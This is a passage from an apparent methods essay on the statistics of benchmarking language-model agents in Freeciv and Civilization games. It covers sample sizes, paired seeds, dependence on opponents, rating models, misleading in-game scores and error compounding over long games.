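Suppose model A wins 50% of its games and model B wins 60%. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of games each model has to play is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, known as the power. The variance of a single result, σ², is 0.25 for a win rate near 50%, and d is the gap of 0.10. So

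n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 392

A CivBench VI game costs $31 to $229, so 392 games cost about $12,000 to $90,000 per model, and comparing two models costs twice as much. Each game takes two to eight hours, so one computer would need 33 to 131 days to play one model's games.

Detecting a 30-point gap in win rate takes about 44 games per model, while detecting a 5-point gap takes 1,568. No model in CivBench VI played more than eight games, and with eight games per model, the formula gives a detectable gap of 70 points. To match the standard error of an MMLU score, a model with a 50% win rate would need about 40,000 games.

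Comparing agents by a detailed score can take fewer games than comparing them by wins and losses. In the ten-game comparison of Freeciv scaffolds, SAGA led CoS by 12.9 points, and SAGA's scores had a standard deviation of about 14. If CoS's scores varied as much, the formula gives about 19 games per scaffold to detect a true lead of that size, so ten were too few, but not by much. Using a detailed score only helps if it measures what the evaluator cares about, and a Freeciv score can reward the wrong things.

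### Playing both models on the same seeds

Giving both models the same starting positions cancels some of the luck, just as asking them the same GSM8K questions does. If both models' results have the same variance and a correlation of r, the required number of games falls from n to n × (1 − r). For the comparison of 50% with 60%:

| Correlation between paired games | Games per model | Cost per model in CivBench VI |
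|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | $12,000 to $90,000 |
| 0.2 | 314 | $10,000 to $72,000 |
| 0.5 | 196 | $6,000 to $45,000 |
| 0.8 | 79 | $2,400 to $18,000 |

A correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores in paired games halves the number of games needed to compare them. Nobody has published this correlation for two models in Freeciv or Civilization, so an experimenter would have to estimate it from a trial set of games.

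The correlation is probably lower in long games, because by turn 200 the shared seed may explain little beyond the quality of the land. Both models keep the same map, so a fertile valley can help both throughout the game. But the combat rolls stop matching soon after the first different action, and later the models may face different problems. One might be at war with a neighbour that is the other's ally.

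Better software can make two games share more of their luck. A game could use separate lists of random numbers for combat, barbarians and villages, so that visiting a village wouldn't change the rolls in a battle. Buffalo and colleagues instead calculate each number from the seed and the identity of the event. An attack by a particular unit on a particular city on turn 30 would then get the same roll in both games, whatever had happened before. This can't help with a battle that takes place in only one of them. According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), adding such a system to an existing simulation may mean rebuilding parts of it, and careful matching matters less when the effect is large, since a large effect is visible anyway.

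Experimenters also have to choose between more starting positions and more games from each one. Liu and colleagues play 360 games, eight from each of 45 positions. Suppose that half the variance in scores comes from the starting position. Playing eight games from each position then inflates the variance of the overall average by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 360 games estimate an agent's average over all possible positions about as well as 80 games from 80 different positions. The loss is smaller when comparing two agents on the same 45 positions, because luck that affects both equally cancels out. Repeats are still useful for measuring how much an agent's results vary from the same starting position.

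Budget often determines how many runs a study uses to average out luck. The protocol of *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with incomplete information, specifies 900 runs per method, with three samples of the model's behaviour on each of 300 shared seeds, but the main results use one sample on each of 40 seeds.

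## What does a win show when it depends on the opponents?

MMLU gives every model the same questions, but the difficulty of a Freeciv position depends on the other players, who respond to what the agent does. If the agent leaves a border city empty, a weak rival may miss the chance to capture it, while a strong one may take it on the next turn. The same play can win one game and lose another, so a score means little unless the reader knows who the opponents were.

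### What "normal" means in Freeciv

Built-in AI is the usual opponent because it costs almost nothing to run and changes only when the game does. Liu and colleagues set all three of their agent's rivals to Freeciv's "normal" level in every game. This keeps the level from confounding a comparison between two agents, but the result may not hold at other levels. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of language models across Freeciv's levels.

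The levels differ in more than skill. The source code of Freeciv 2.6 uses the level to set four things: how often the AI reverses a decision at random, how much its research costs, how highly it values new cities, and which handicaps apply. Freeciv's *difficulty.c File Reference*, which documents version 3.2, the series that Liu and colleagues use, still lists all four. A player in the forum thread *Difficulty settings as a new player* summarized the levels from the code of version 2.5. Together, the older code and the summary give this picture:

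| Level | Random reversals | Research cost | Value of new cities | Examples of special treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40% | 2.5 times normal | 10% of normal | Never builds planes |
| Easy | 30% | Normal | 10% of normal | Never builds planes |
| Normal | None | Normal | Normal | Changes government without a period of anarchy |
| Hard | None | Normal | Normal | Also sees hidden enemy units when choosing targets |
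| Cheating | None | Normal, before bonuses | Normal | Also gets bonuses from the ruleset |

The novice AI works out what to do, then does the opposite 40% of the time, but only for certain decisions, such as whether to spend gold or attack a target.

Beating the "cheating" level therefore means overcoming its bonuses rather than beating a cleverer player. The level names haven't always matched the advantages. OSDN's *Ticket #42333* (2021) reports that the "hard" AI ignored the limits on tax rates while the "cheating" AI obeyed them, until the developers fixed the fault. According to Civilization Wiki, the original *Civilization* also relied on advantages at higher levels, because its computer players followed a long list of if-then rules and couldn't adapt.

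In *Difficulty settings as a new player*, a player argues that three rules affect difficulty more than the chosen difficulty level does: how close together cities can be, whether trade routes are allowed, and whether celebrating cities grow quickly. The built-in AI makes good use of all three. Civ2civ3, the main ruleset in Liu and colleagues' study, keeps cities further apart than the classic ruleset and removes the growth from celebrations. A "normal" opponent might therefore be weaker under civ2civ3 than under the classic ruleset. This is one player's opinion, but an experimenter could test it by running the same agent under both rulesets.

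### Learning one opponent's habits

Freeciv21's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a guide to the AI in an offshoot of Freeciv, describes the AI as challenging for beginners but too easy for experienced players, mostly because it is so predictable. For example, it gives an ally all its technologies and maps, and attacks only if the ally builds a spaceship. The guide warns that its text is over 20 years old, so current versions may behave differently. A post in the forum thread *Best settings for limiting AI aggressiveness* says that even the hardest levels don't stay challenging for long once a player knows the AI's weak points. An agent that discovers a weak point, such as the free technologies for allies, can raise its score with a strategy that would fail against an opponent who wanted something in return.

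Training gives an agent many chances to find such tricks. Liu and colleagues tested their trained Qwen3-8B from unseen starting positions, but against the same built-in opponents as in training. Some of its large gain over the untrained model could therefore come from knowing how those opponents behave. Testing it against "hard" players or other agents would show how much of the gain carries over.

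The choice of opponents also affects which positions count as good. To find scoreboard traps, Liu and colleagues let "normal" built-in players finish the game from each saved position and compared the average final scores. A rich nation with few defenders might do well in these games but badly against more aggressive neighbours.

In StarSkirmish, a benchmark in which models write StarCraft programs, learning the opponents' habits is part of the task. A model can practise against the same 13 programs that its own program faces in the test.

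### From random choices to expert strategy

CivBench V puts language models in the same games as built-in AI and fits one set of ratings to all of them. Chen and colleagues tested seven models, each in the Simple and Briefed set-ups, for 14 combinations in total. Four were statistically indistinguishable from the built-in AI:

| Player | Rating | p-value for the difference from 1500 |
|---|---|---|
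| Kimi-K2.5, Briefed | 1503 | 0.69 |
| Built-in AI | 1500 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Simple | 1497 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3.5, Briefed | 1496 | 0.74 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Briefed | 1491 | 0.36 |
| Null agent | 1339 | |

The built-in AI rates only 161 points above the null agent, which chooses research and policies at random. This gives the built-in AI an expected result of about 72% against the null agent. The gap is small for a strategy that reflects more than a decade of work by volunteers, probably because the same software moves the units for both. A 50-point difference between two models, which would be minor in chess, is almost a third of this gap.

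A better strategist than the built-in AI could score well above 1500, but nobody knows how far above, because no human experts have played in the benchmark.

The null agent played 50 separate games, all against built-in AI. Chen and colleagues conclude that every language model outperformed it, but no model played against it. The conclusion assumes that a player's results against the built-in AI predict its results against everyone else.

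### Eight players and one winner

A game with many players adds another difficulty, because a player's chances depend on what all the others are trying to do. In CivBench V, for example, the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with each other because both strongly committed to a scientific victory in nearly 90% of their shared games.

The choice of opponents can change a player's rating. CivBench V estimates each player's chance of victory throughout the game, averages the estimates, and divides the result by the strongest player's average. Suppose a science player averages a 40% chance of winning and a culture player averages 20%, which gives the culture player a standing of 20/40 = 0.5. If a second, equally good science player replaces one of the weaker players, the two science players might average 25% each while the culture player stays at 20%. The culture player's standing then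 rises to 20/25 = 0.8, although neither it nor the first science player has changed how it plays.

Other players can also join forces against whoever is ahead. Chen and colleagues point out that rivals can attack a player who heads straight for one kind of victory, or scheme against an early leader. They don't measure how often this happened. If this is common, a strong agent may do worse by showing its strength early, and an agent in third place may win because the top two fight each other.

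In 146 of the 551 games that Chen and colleagues used for their estimates, the player with the best standing over the game did not win. When they adjusted these games to rank the winner first, the overall order of the ratings stayed the same.

### Strength as a single number

Elo ratings belong to a family called Bradley–Terry models, which give each player one strength, s. The chance that A beats B is

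P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

and setting s = 10^(rating/400) turns this into the Elo formula. The model makes a strong prediction. If A wins two games out of three against B, and B wins two out of three against C, then A must win four out of five against C, because the odds multiply: 2 × 2 = 4 to 1.

Predictions based on ratings can fail badly in a strategy game. For example, three Freeciv agents might play two-player games against each other. Rusher attacks early, Builder expands with few defenders, and Turtle fortifies its cities before expanding. Rusher beats Builder 80% of the time, Builder beats Turtle 80% of the time, and Turtle beats Rusher 80% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each pair plays equally often, each agent wins half its games and all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict a 50% win rate for every pairing, but the actual rate is always 80% or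 20%.

Now add two exact copies of Builder and let every agent play every other equally often:

| Agent | Average win rate | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rusher | 65% | 1587 |
| Builder (three copies) | 50% | 1500 |
| Turtle | 35% | 1413 |

Rusher now leads Turtle by 174 points, which predicts that it will win 73% of their games, but it still loses 80% of them. No agent has become better or worse, and playing more games would only make these ratings more precise.

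*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Elo for its sensitivity to duplicates. The paper studies chatbot rankings, where many users may submit similar prompts. An Elo rating reflects average performance, so whatever is common in the pool counts most. In the paper's simulation, developers who kept maximizing Elo produced models that specialized in the most common skill and neglected the rest.

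Their alternative treats evaluation as a game in which players choose models and prompts. It looks for an equilibrium, where no player gains by switching choices, and rates each model by how well it would do against the equilibrium choices. They designed the calculation so that copies split the original's weight. In the Freeciv example, this would give Rusher, Builder and Turtle a third of the weight each, with the three Builders splitting theirs, and all the agents would again be rated equal. That removes the effect of the copies, but a single rating for each agent still doesn't show that Turtle beats Rusher. Liu, Gemp and colleagues tested the method on 17 models answering 500 chat prompts, with another model as judge, so its value for long games is unknown.

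CivBench V's ratings also depend on the pool of opponents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced only GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B, the other version of itself and the game's built-in AI. In 18 of its 28 games, built-in AI held four of the eight seats, while Kimi-K2.5's games always had two built-in players. The fitted model corrects for this difference if a single number can describe a player's strength, but not if Sonnet is unusually good or bad against built-in AI in particular.

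### Do models really beat each other in circles?

In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for circles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, among 20 language models playing five board games. Every pair met three times in each game. The researchers drew an arrow from the winner of each best-of-three match to the loser, then searched for arrows that formed a loop.

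| Game | Loops found | Models in the largest loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 93 | 17 |
| Free-style, with rules agreed by the players | 93 | 19 |
| Reversi | 79 | 17 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 79 | 19 |
| Chess | 8 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues take the loops as evidence that ability in one matchup doesn't carry over to others, and that models' play is unstable. But luck could explain many of the loops, because with only three games per pair, the weaker player often wins the match. If 20 identical players decided every match by a coin toss, each of the 1,140 groups of three would have a one-in-four chance of forming a loop, giving an expected total of 285. Zhou and colleagues may have counted loops differently, so 285 isn't directly comparable with their 93, but many loops can appear without any rock-paper-scissors pattern.

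Most of the chess games were draws, which add no arrow, so chess had fewer chances to form a loop. Its low loop count therefore doesn't mean that a single number describes strength better in chess than in the other games. Replaying each pairing in one suspected loop a hundred times would give better evidence than counting loops across the whole tournament.

### When opponents vote

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, gives clearer evidence that results can depend on who else is playing. The game resembles the television show *Survivor*. Seven models with anonymized names talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and estimated each model's skill, λ, with a version of Bradley–Terry for many players:

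P(model i wins) = λ_i / (sum of λ over all seven players)

GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex at 2.86. Against six opponents with a skill of 1 each, it should win 5.64/11.64 = 48% of games. Against GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose skills add up to 14.2, it should win 28%. A raw win rate would reflect both the model's skill and the opponents it happened to face, and the formula corrects for the opponents.

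It can't correct for favouritism. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other models to vote for a finalist from their own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists, though the Anthropic effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The names were hidden, so voters may have found a familiar style persuasive.

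Eleven of the 49 models came from OpenAI, so its finalists often had voters inclined to favour them. Adding more Claude models to the pool might lower the OpenAI models' ratings even if those models didn't change. Murphy accepts that this makes the scoring questionable, because the formula treats skill as independent of who else is playing. Favouritism probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since both are OpenAI models, but it could account for part of their lead over Claude.

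### Graded opponents

A set of fixed opponents of known strength avoids some of these problems. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for eight board and card games, using game-playing programs from an online competition site. The level 0 opponent plays random legal moves. Programs at each higher level usually win 70% to 90% of their games against the level below. Each of these higher levels has up to four programs that work in different ways, depending on availability, which makes it harder for a model to advance by exploiting one program's weakness.

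A model moves up when it wins at least half of its decisive games against a level. Its final score is the level where it stops plus its progress there, which is twice its win rate. For example, a model that beats level 1 and then wins 34% against level 2 finishes at level 2 with 68% progress. Matches use the same random seeds for every model, and each model plays from every seat equally often.

Playing each model against a fixed set of graded programs keeps the scale the same when new models arrive. It also takes fewer games. A full tournament among 20 models needs 190 pairings, and a twenty-first model adds 20 more, while with graded opponents a new model plays only the fixed programs.

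Nobody has built a scale like this for Freeciv. Someone would first have to test its built-in levels against each other to find out whether "hard" beats "normal" and by how much. The steps would also be specific to Freeciv. Li and colleagues warn that a level in one game isn't equivalent to the same level in another. A 70% to 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of 147 to 382 Elo points, so the whole distance from the null agent to the built-in AI in CivBench V would make only one step.

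### Opponents that are too strong or too weak

Fixed opponents are useful only if the models sometimes win and sometimes lose. In BotzoneBench's chess games, DeepSeek-3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-235B all beat the random player but won no games against level 1. They might differ considerably in chess skill, but this test couldn't detect it. The opposite problem arose in two-player Texas Hold'em, where Gemini 3 Pro won at least half its games against the strongest level available.

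StarSkirmish shows the same floor with newer models. McPheeters reports that the top model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games under the one-hour limit against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, three of the best human-written programs. A test that used only these three opponents would place all nine models between 0% and 7%.

When a model loses almost every game, real differences in strength barely change its win rate. On the Elo scale, a drop in win rate from 7% to 4% is a loss of about 100 points. Between evenly matched players, the same loss would lower the win rate by 14 percentage points. Detecting a 100-point difference with 80% power takes about 900 games per model at the low win rates and about 180 near 50%.

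Civilization benchmarks have the same problem, and they use fewer games. Agents won three of 23 games in CivBench VI. Andrews and colleagues also designed a scenario called Cry Havoc that starts the agent at a severe disadvantage, but left it out of their results. At the current level of play, counting wins in that scenario might not separate the models at all.

Mixing weak and strong opponents keeps scores away from 0% and 100%, but the proportion of each can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A wins 90% of games against weak opponents and 10% against strong ones, while model B wins 75% and 25%. With ten weak opponents and three strong ones, A scores 72% and B 63%. With three weak and ten strong, A scores 28% and B 37%. McPheeters replaced Elo with an average win rate against a fixed set of opponents, partly to make scores comparable across generations of models. The scores are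 comparable only while that set stays the same. Reporting win rates against each opponent would show whether a model leads because it beats strong opponents or because it loses fewer games to weak ones.

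## How does the length of the game change the score and its meaning?

A GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps to solve. A strategy game can run for hundreds of turns, and the evaluator often decides when to stop it. That decision can change which agent scores higher, because some good moves lower the score at first and raise it much later.

### Why evaluators stop early

Some benchmarks stop games early partly to save money, since a full game of CivBench VI can take eight hours and cost more than $200. Jin and colleagues, who stopped their Freeciv games at turn 150, also argue that later turns reveal little about an agent's reasoning, because the most important decisions come early and early advantages snowball after turn 150. But they list the cut-off as a limitation too, saying that 150 turns are too few to balance every trade-off, which makes it hard to keep agents from building too many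 military units.

The snowball argument assumes that the player with the higher score at the cut-off also has the better position. Suppose player A gains one point per turn from the start. Player B spends 30 turns on settlers and granaries, which add nothing to the score, and then gains 1.5 points per turn. B catches up at turn 90, so a game that stops earlier gives A the higher score.

| Game stops at turn | Player A | Player B |
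|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 45 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 120 | 120 | 135 |

Suppose agent A plays for early growth and agent B plans further ahead. A wins any game shorter than 90 turns and B wins any longer one, although neither changes how it plays. A 60-turn game therefore measures early growth. A's plan is the right one if the players know that the game ends at turn 60, but if they don't, the benchmark penalizes B for planning ahead.

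In Freeciv, pirates invade once a player's score passes a threshold. Qi and colleagues found that agents using the Mastaba scaffold grew faster than those using BaseLang, so pirates invaded them sooner, and in some games the BaseLang agent survived longer. The same pair of games could therefore favour Mastaba if scored before the invasion and BaseLang if scored after it.

Differences between models may also take a long time to appear. In CivBench VI, Andrews and colleagues recorded these average scores:

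| Turn | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96.6 ± 9.6 | 91.8 ± 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 394 ± 86 | 320 ± 84 | 74 |
| 200 | 547 ± 110 | 418 ± 112 | 129 |

The gap between the models grew faster than the spread between games. If the ± figures are standard deviations, an experimenter would need about 39 games per model to detect the gap at turn 50, but only 12 at turn 200. Both come to roughly 2,000 turns per model, so the longer games would not reduce the total amount of play by much. These averages come from so few games that the gaps could also be due to chance.

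Games that run to their natural end differ in length, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. Scores keep growing during play, so a game that lasts 326 turns will usually produce a higher score than one a rival wins on turn 230. Andrews and colleagues therefore divide the agent's score by the winner's, which corrects for length but makes the result depend on the winner. They note that a Claude game that ran to turn 326 against a strong Korea could get a lower adjusted score than a GPT game that ended at turn 230 against weaker opponents.

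### Scoreboard traps

Liu and colleagues measured how often the current score points the wrong way. Let S(x) be a player's score in position x, and Y(x) the average final score that follows from it. Positions a and b form a scoreboard trap if

S(a) > S(b) but Y(a) < Y(b)

In Freeciv, Y is the average over eight replays in which the built-in AI plays to the end of the game. Liu and colleagues took a position every five turns, from turn 10 to turn 115, in 40 games of 120 turns each. They paired positions that came from different games and were at most ten turns apart. They counted a pair as decidable only if its two Y values differed by more than twice their combined standard error, because luck in the replays could easily have reversed a smaller difference.

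Of 57,846 decidable pairs, 26% were traps. The rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 29% in the fifth tenth and 8% in the last. The recorded positions start at turn 10, so the 55% comes from that turn alone. At that point, choosing the player with the lower score would have been right slightly more than half the time. Freeciv's classic ruleset gave almost the same overall rate, 27%.

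Traps also turned up in seven other games:

| Game | What counts as the current score | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race to bring pieces home | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of the remaining pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Go (9 × 9 board) | Area held | 39% |
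| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

In Othello, the player with more discs usually did worse. The rates depend on the programs that finished the games as well as on the rules. The Hearts program played at random and the Go program was deliberately weak, so stronger play might give different rates.

An evaluator who has to stop a game early might ask a language model to judge who is really ahead. Liu and colleagues tried this with six models, which picked the better position in only 26% to 34% of Freeciv traps. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 34%, and warning it that the score could mislead raised its accuracy to 38%.

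Those figures cover traps only, where choosing the higher score is always wrong. On other pairs, where it is always right, GPT-6 Astra got 82%. If 26% of all pairs are traps, its overall accuracy would be

0.26 × 34% + 0.74 × 82% ≈ 70%

which is worse than the 74% from always choosing the higher score. A much smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained on the replay results got 78% of traps and 88% of other pairs right, or about 85% overall by the same calculation. Strong general models therefore can't yet replace the replays, although a trained judge comes closer.

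### Traps on the same map

Since the paired positions came from different games, the map might explain the traps. A player on good land could be behind on turn 30 and still have much better prospects. Liu and colleagues test this by comparing same and different starts in games from the training of their Freeciv agent.

| Turns | Trap rate, same start | Trap rate, different starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 23% | 30% |
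| 30–49 | 18% | 11% |
| 50–69 | 22% | 4% |
| 70–89 | 10% | 2% |
| 90–119 | 7% | 1% |

Map luck can't be the only cause of traps, because they still occur when the map is the same. From turn 30 on, they are more common between games with the same start, probably because leads from a good start tend to last.

Not all of these traps are investments that paid off late. Each position here had one real outcome instead of an average over eight replays, so some leaders may have fallen behind because they lost an important battle.

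### Does the score get less reliable in longer games?

Liu and colleagues also report that the current Freeciv score predicts the final score less well in longer games. They ran ten games on small maps at each of three lengths. Every five turns, they measured the correlation between the current score and the final score, then averaged these correlations. They did the same for the replay average, Y.

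| Game length | Correlation of current score with final score | Correlation of replay average with final score | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 turns | 0.81 | 0.98 | 30% |
| 70 turns | 0.53 | 0.95 | 31% |
| 80 turns | 0.12 | 0.58 | 54% |

Ten games give only a rough estimate of a correlation, so the evidence that twenty extra turns make the score almost useless is weak. If each average behaved like a single correlation from ten games, the 95% interval would be 0.37 to 0.95 for the 60-turn games and −0.55 to 0.70 for the 80-turn games. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Averaging over turns makes the estimates only slightly more precise than this, because turns within a game are closely related.

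The replay average also became a worse predictor, with its correlation falling from 0.98 at 60 turns to 0.58 at 80. Early in the 80-turn games, its correlation was only 0.10 to 0.39, and Liu and colleagues conclude that such positions need more replays. The outcomes of these particular games were hard to predict even from replays, which explains only part of the drop in the score's correlation. The score's correlation was 83% as large as the replay average's at 60 turns, but only 21% as large at 80.

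The trap rates don't fit a simple rise with game length either. The main measurement found a rate of 26% at 120 turns, but it should be well above 54% if the rates kept rising after 80 turns. The main measurement used 40 games and a different procedure, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. In the trained agent's 120-turn games, the rank correlation between current and final score was about 0.35 in turns 10–29, 0.78 in turns 50–69, and 0.98 at the end.

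There is good evidence that Freeciv's score is a poor guide early in a game and a reliable one near the end, but only weak evidence that longer games make the score worse in general. A better test would measure how well the score at turn 40 predicts the scores at turns 60, 80, 100 and 120 in a few hundred 120-turn games, which would keep the maps and players the same at every length.

### Estimating the chance of winning

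Counting wins avoids the problem of misleading in-game scores, because winning is the aim of the game. But wins are rare, and agents won just three of 23 games in CivBench VI. In an eight-player game, all seven losers also count the same, however close some came to winning. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model for CivBench V that estimates, at each turn, every player's chance of winning the game.

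The model receives 23 measurements for each player, plus the share of the turn limit that has passed. The measurements cover science, culture, economy, growth, religion, diplomatic influence, war, happiness and the in-game score. One is the number of technologies that the leader has and the player lacks. A small neural network compares all the players and gives them probabilities that add up to 100%. Chen and colleagues trained it on 551 games, 194 of them between copies of the built-in AI, and tested it only on games not used in training.

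Accuracy here is measured by the AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen position of an eventual winner a higher estimate than a randomly chosen position of a loser. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.865, compared with 0.825 for a simple formula based on each player's share of the total score.

The score favours conquest more than the modest gap suggests, because conquest brings cities, land and people, which all add points. A benchmark that used only the score would therefore favour agents that fight, even if peaceful agents won just as often.

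Chen and colleagues give later turns more weight when they average the estimates. In 26.5% of the games, the player with the best average still did not win, for instance because a rival won a surprise scientific victory. Correcting for this by ranking the winner first changes only a few neighbouring places below the top ten.

The estimates still depend on how past players won, so an agent with a new kind of strategy might look weak until the turn it wins. Chen and colleagues tested a related problem by separating games with language models from games without them, so that the network had to predict games unlike those it was trained on. Its AUC fell to 0.844, still higher than the score formula's 0.813. The network also receives data from only one turn at a time, so its estimates can miss the momentum of a military campaign.

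### Small errors over thousands of steps

A long game gives an agent more chances to make mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and no error can be repaired, then

P(no error in n steps) = p^n

| Reliability per step | 8 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92.3% | 13.4% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 81.9% | 13.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 81.9% |

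Long tasks can separate models that look equal on short ones. The longest GSM8K problems take eight steps, while a long game could plausibly take 2,000 actions. On eight-step problems, a model with 99.99% reliability per step would lead one with 99.9% by only 0.7 points, which a few faulty answer keys could hide. Over 2,000 steps, it would lead by 68 points.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number. It then receives words from the list, looks up their numbers and keeps a running total. With one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer, most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, still had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

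Reasoning models did much better. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5's result implies a reliability of 99.99% per word, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's implies 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 points per step became an 18-fold difference in length. (All three are models from 2025.)

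The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, which is often false. Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers, and the more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made on turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not. The Qwen3-8B agents in the Freeciv scaffold comparison played with thinking off, so early blunders may have made later ones more likely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that average accuracy per step in long agent tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

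Success doesn't always fall as fast as the formula predicts, however. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of four lengths. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. The paper stresses that decay can be faster than independent errors would cause. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so on tasks four times as long it should have reached 0.758^4 ≈ 33%, but it managed 22.2%. The same calculation for the ten-model average gives about 34%, far below the actual 50.5%. (Averaging over unequal models accounts for some of that difference, but probably not most of it.)

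*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful null model but not a confirmed law. According to the survey, long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and researchers can't yet predict which will happen.

### Why a game can survive mistakes

In the running-total task, one wrong addition makes every later total wrong. In Freeciv, an agent can often recover from a mistake. If it sends Settlers to a poor site, it can turn them around next turn, and if it starts the wrong building, it can switch production. The agent also gets a new description of the position each turn, so a mistake in its notes doesn't have to persist. Some mistakes are permanent, such as leaving the only city undefended, but many lower the score by only a few points.

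Suppose an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do serious harm. The chance of finishing without a serious error becomes

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

For 99.9% reliability and 2,000 steps:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing without a serious error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.5% |
| 19% | 20% |
| 65% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |

Repairing 90% of errors helps an agent as much as making 90% fewer. The 19% repair rate comes from *ReflectPO* (2026), which tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on two sets of tool-use tasks. Another language model checked each step, and the agent later recovered from 18.74% of its faulty steps. Stronger agents may repair far more, and the rate in Freeciv could be quite different.

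An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from mistakes that produced an error message, though often only after long trial and error. They did worse when nothing prompted them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample included only failed runs, so agents in general probably respond to such evidence more often.

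Freeciv rejects an illegal order immediately, but it sends no error message to an agent that has neglected its granaries for 50 turns. Unreported mistakes like this do more damage in longer games.

### Remembering the plan

A 40-turn plan is useful only if the agent keeps following it. In CivBench VI, agents write down what they intend to do next. Andrews and colleagues checked 142 of these commitments, such as founding a second city, and counted partial completion as half. The agents had carried out 40.8% after five turns, 57.7% after ten and 63.4% after 20. At that point, they had still done nothing about 27.5%. Some of these may have been sensible changes of plan, which the measure can't distinguish from forgetting.

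ASIWorld provides clearer examples of forgetting. Agents read instructions early on but missed details in them hundreds of actions later. They kept working on long tasks that had a visible progress counter, but tended to leave out small final steps that had no counter.

A scaffold can do some of this remembering for the model. When Jin and colleagues removed the part of SAGA that sets new goals every six turns, the number of technologies at turn 150 fell from 13.4 to 5.9 and the number of buildings from 16.3 to 5.9, while the number of cities barely changed. Without the goals, the planner dropped lines of research halfway and switched production before buildings were finished. These interruptions might do little harm in a 20-turn game.

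Changing the length of a task can change which model comes first, even with the same scaffold. In Beyond pass@1, GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate of the ten models on short tasks, but its success rate fell steeply on long ones. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 still succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks.

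## How could an experiment in Freeciv separate model skill from the rest?

An experimenter comparing two models in Freeciv can either fix the scaffold, interface, seeds, opponents and turn limit or vary them on purpose. Fixing them takes fewer games, but the result applies only to the chosen settings.

### One harness, several, or each laboratory's own

In a locked design, every model plays through the same harness. This removes the harness as a confounder, but the ranking applies only to that harness. When Zhang and colleagues ran three models under three harnesses on programming tasks, GPT-5.4 came first under the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 under the middle one and GLM-5.1 under the fullest. If they had used only one harness, they would have found a winner without any sign that another harness favoured a different model.

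A factorial design reveals such reversals because every model plays under every harness. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models under each pair of harnesses and found that the order changed in six of nine cases. Three of those six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts. With only 100 tasks, even the largest gap between two models under one harness, five points, could be luck. The grid of 1,800 attempts cost $216, so more repeats would have been affordable.

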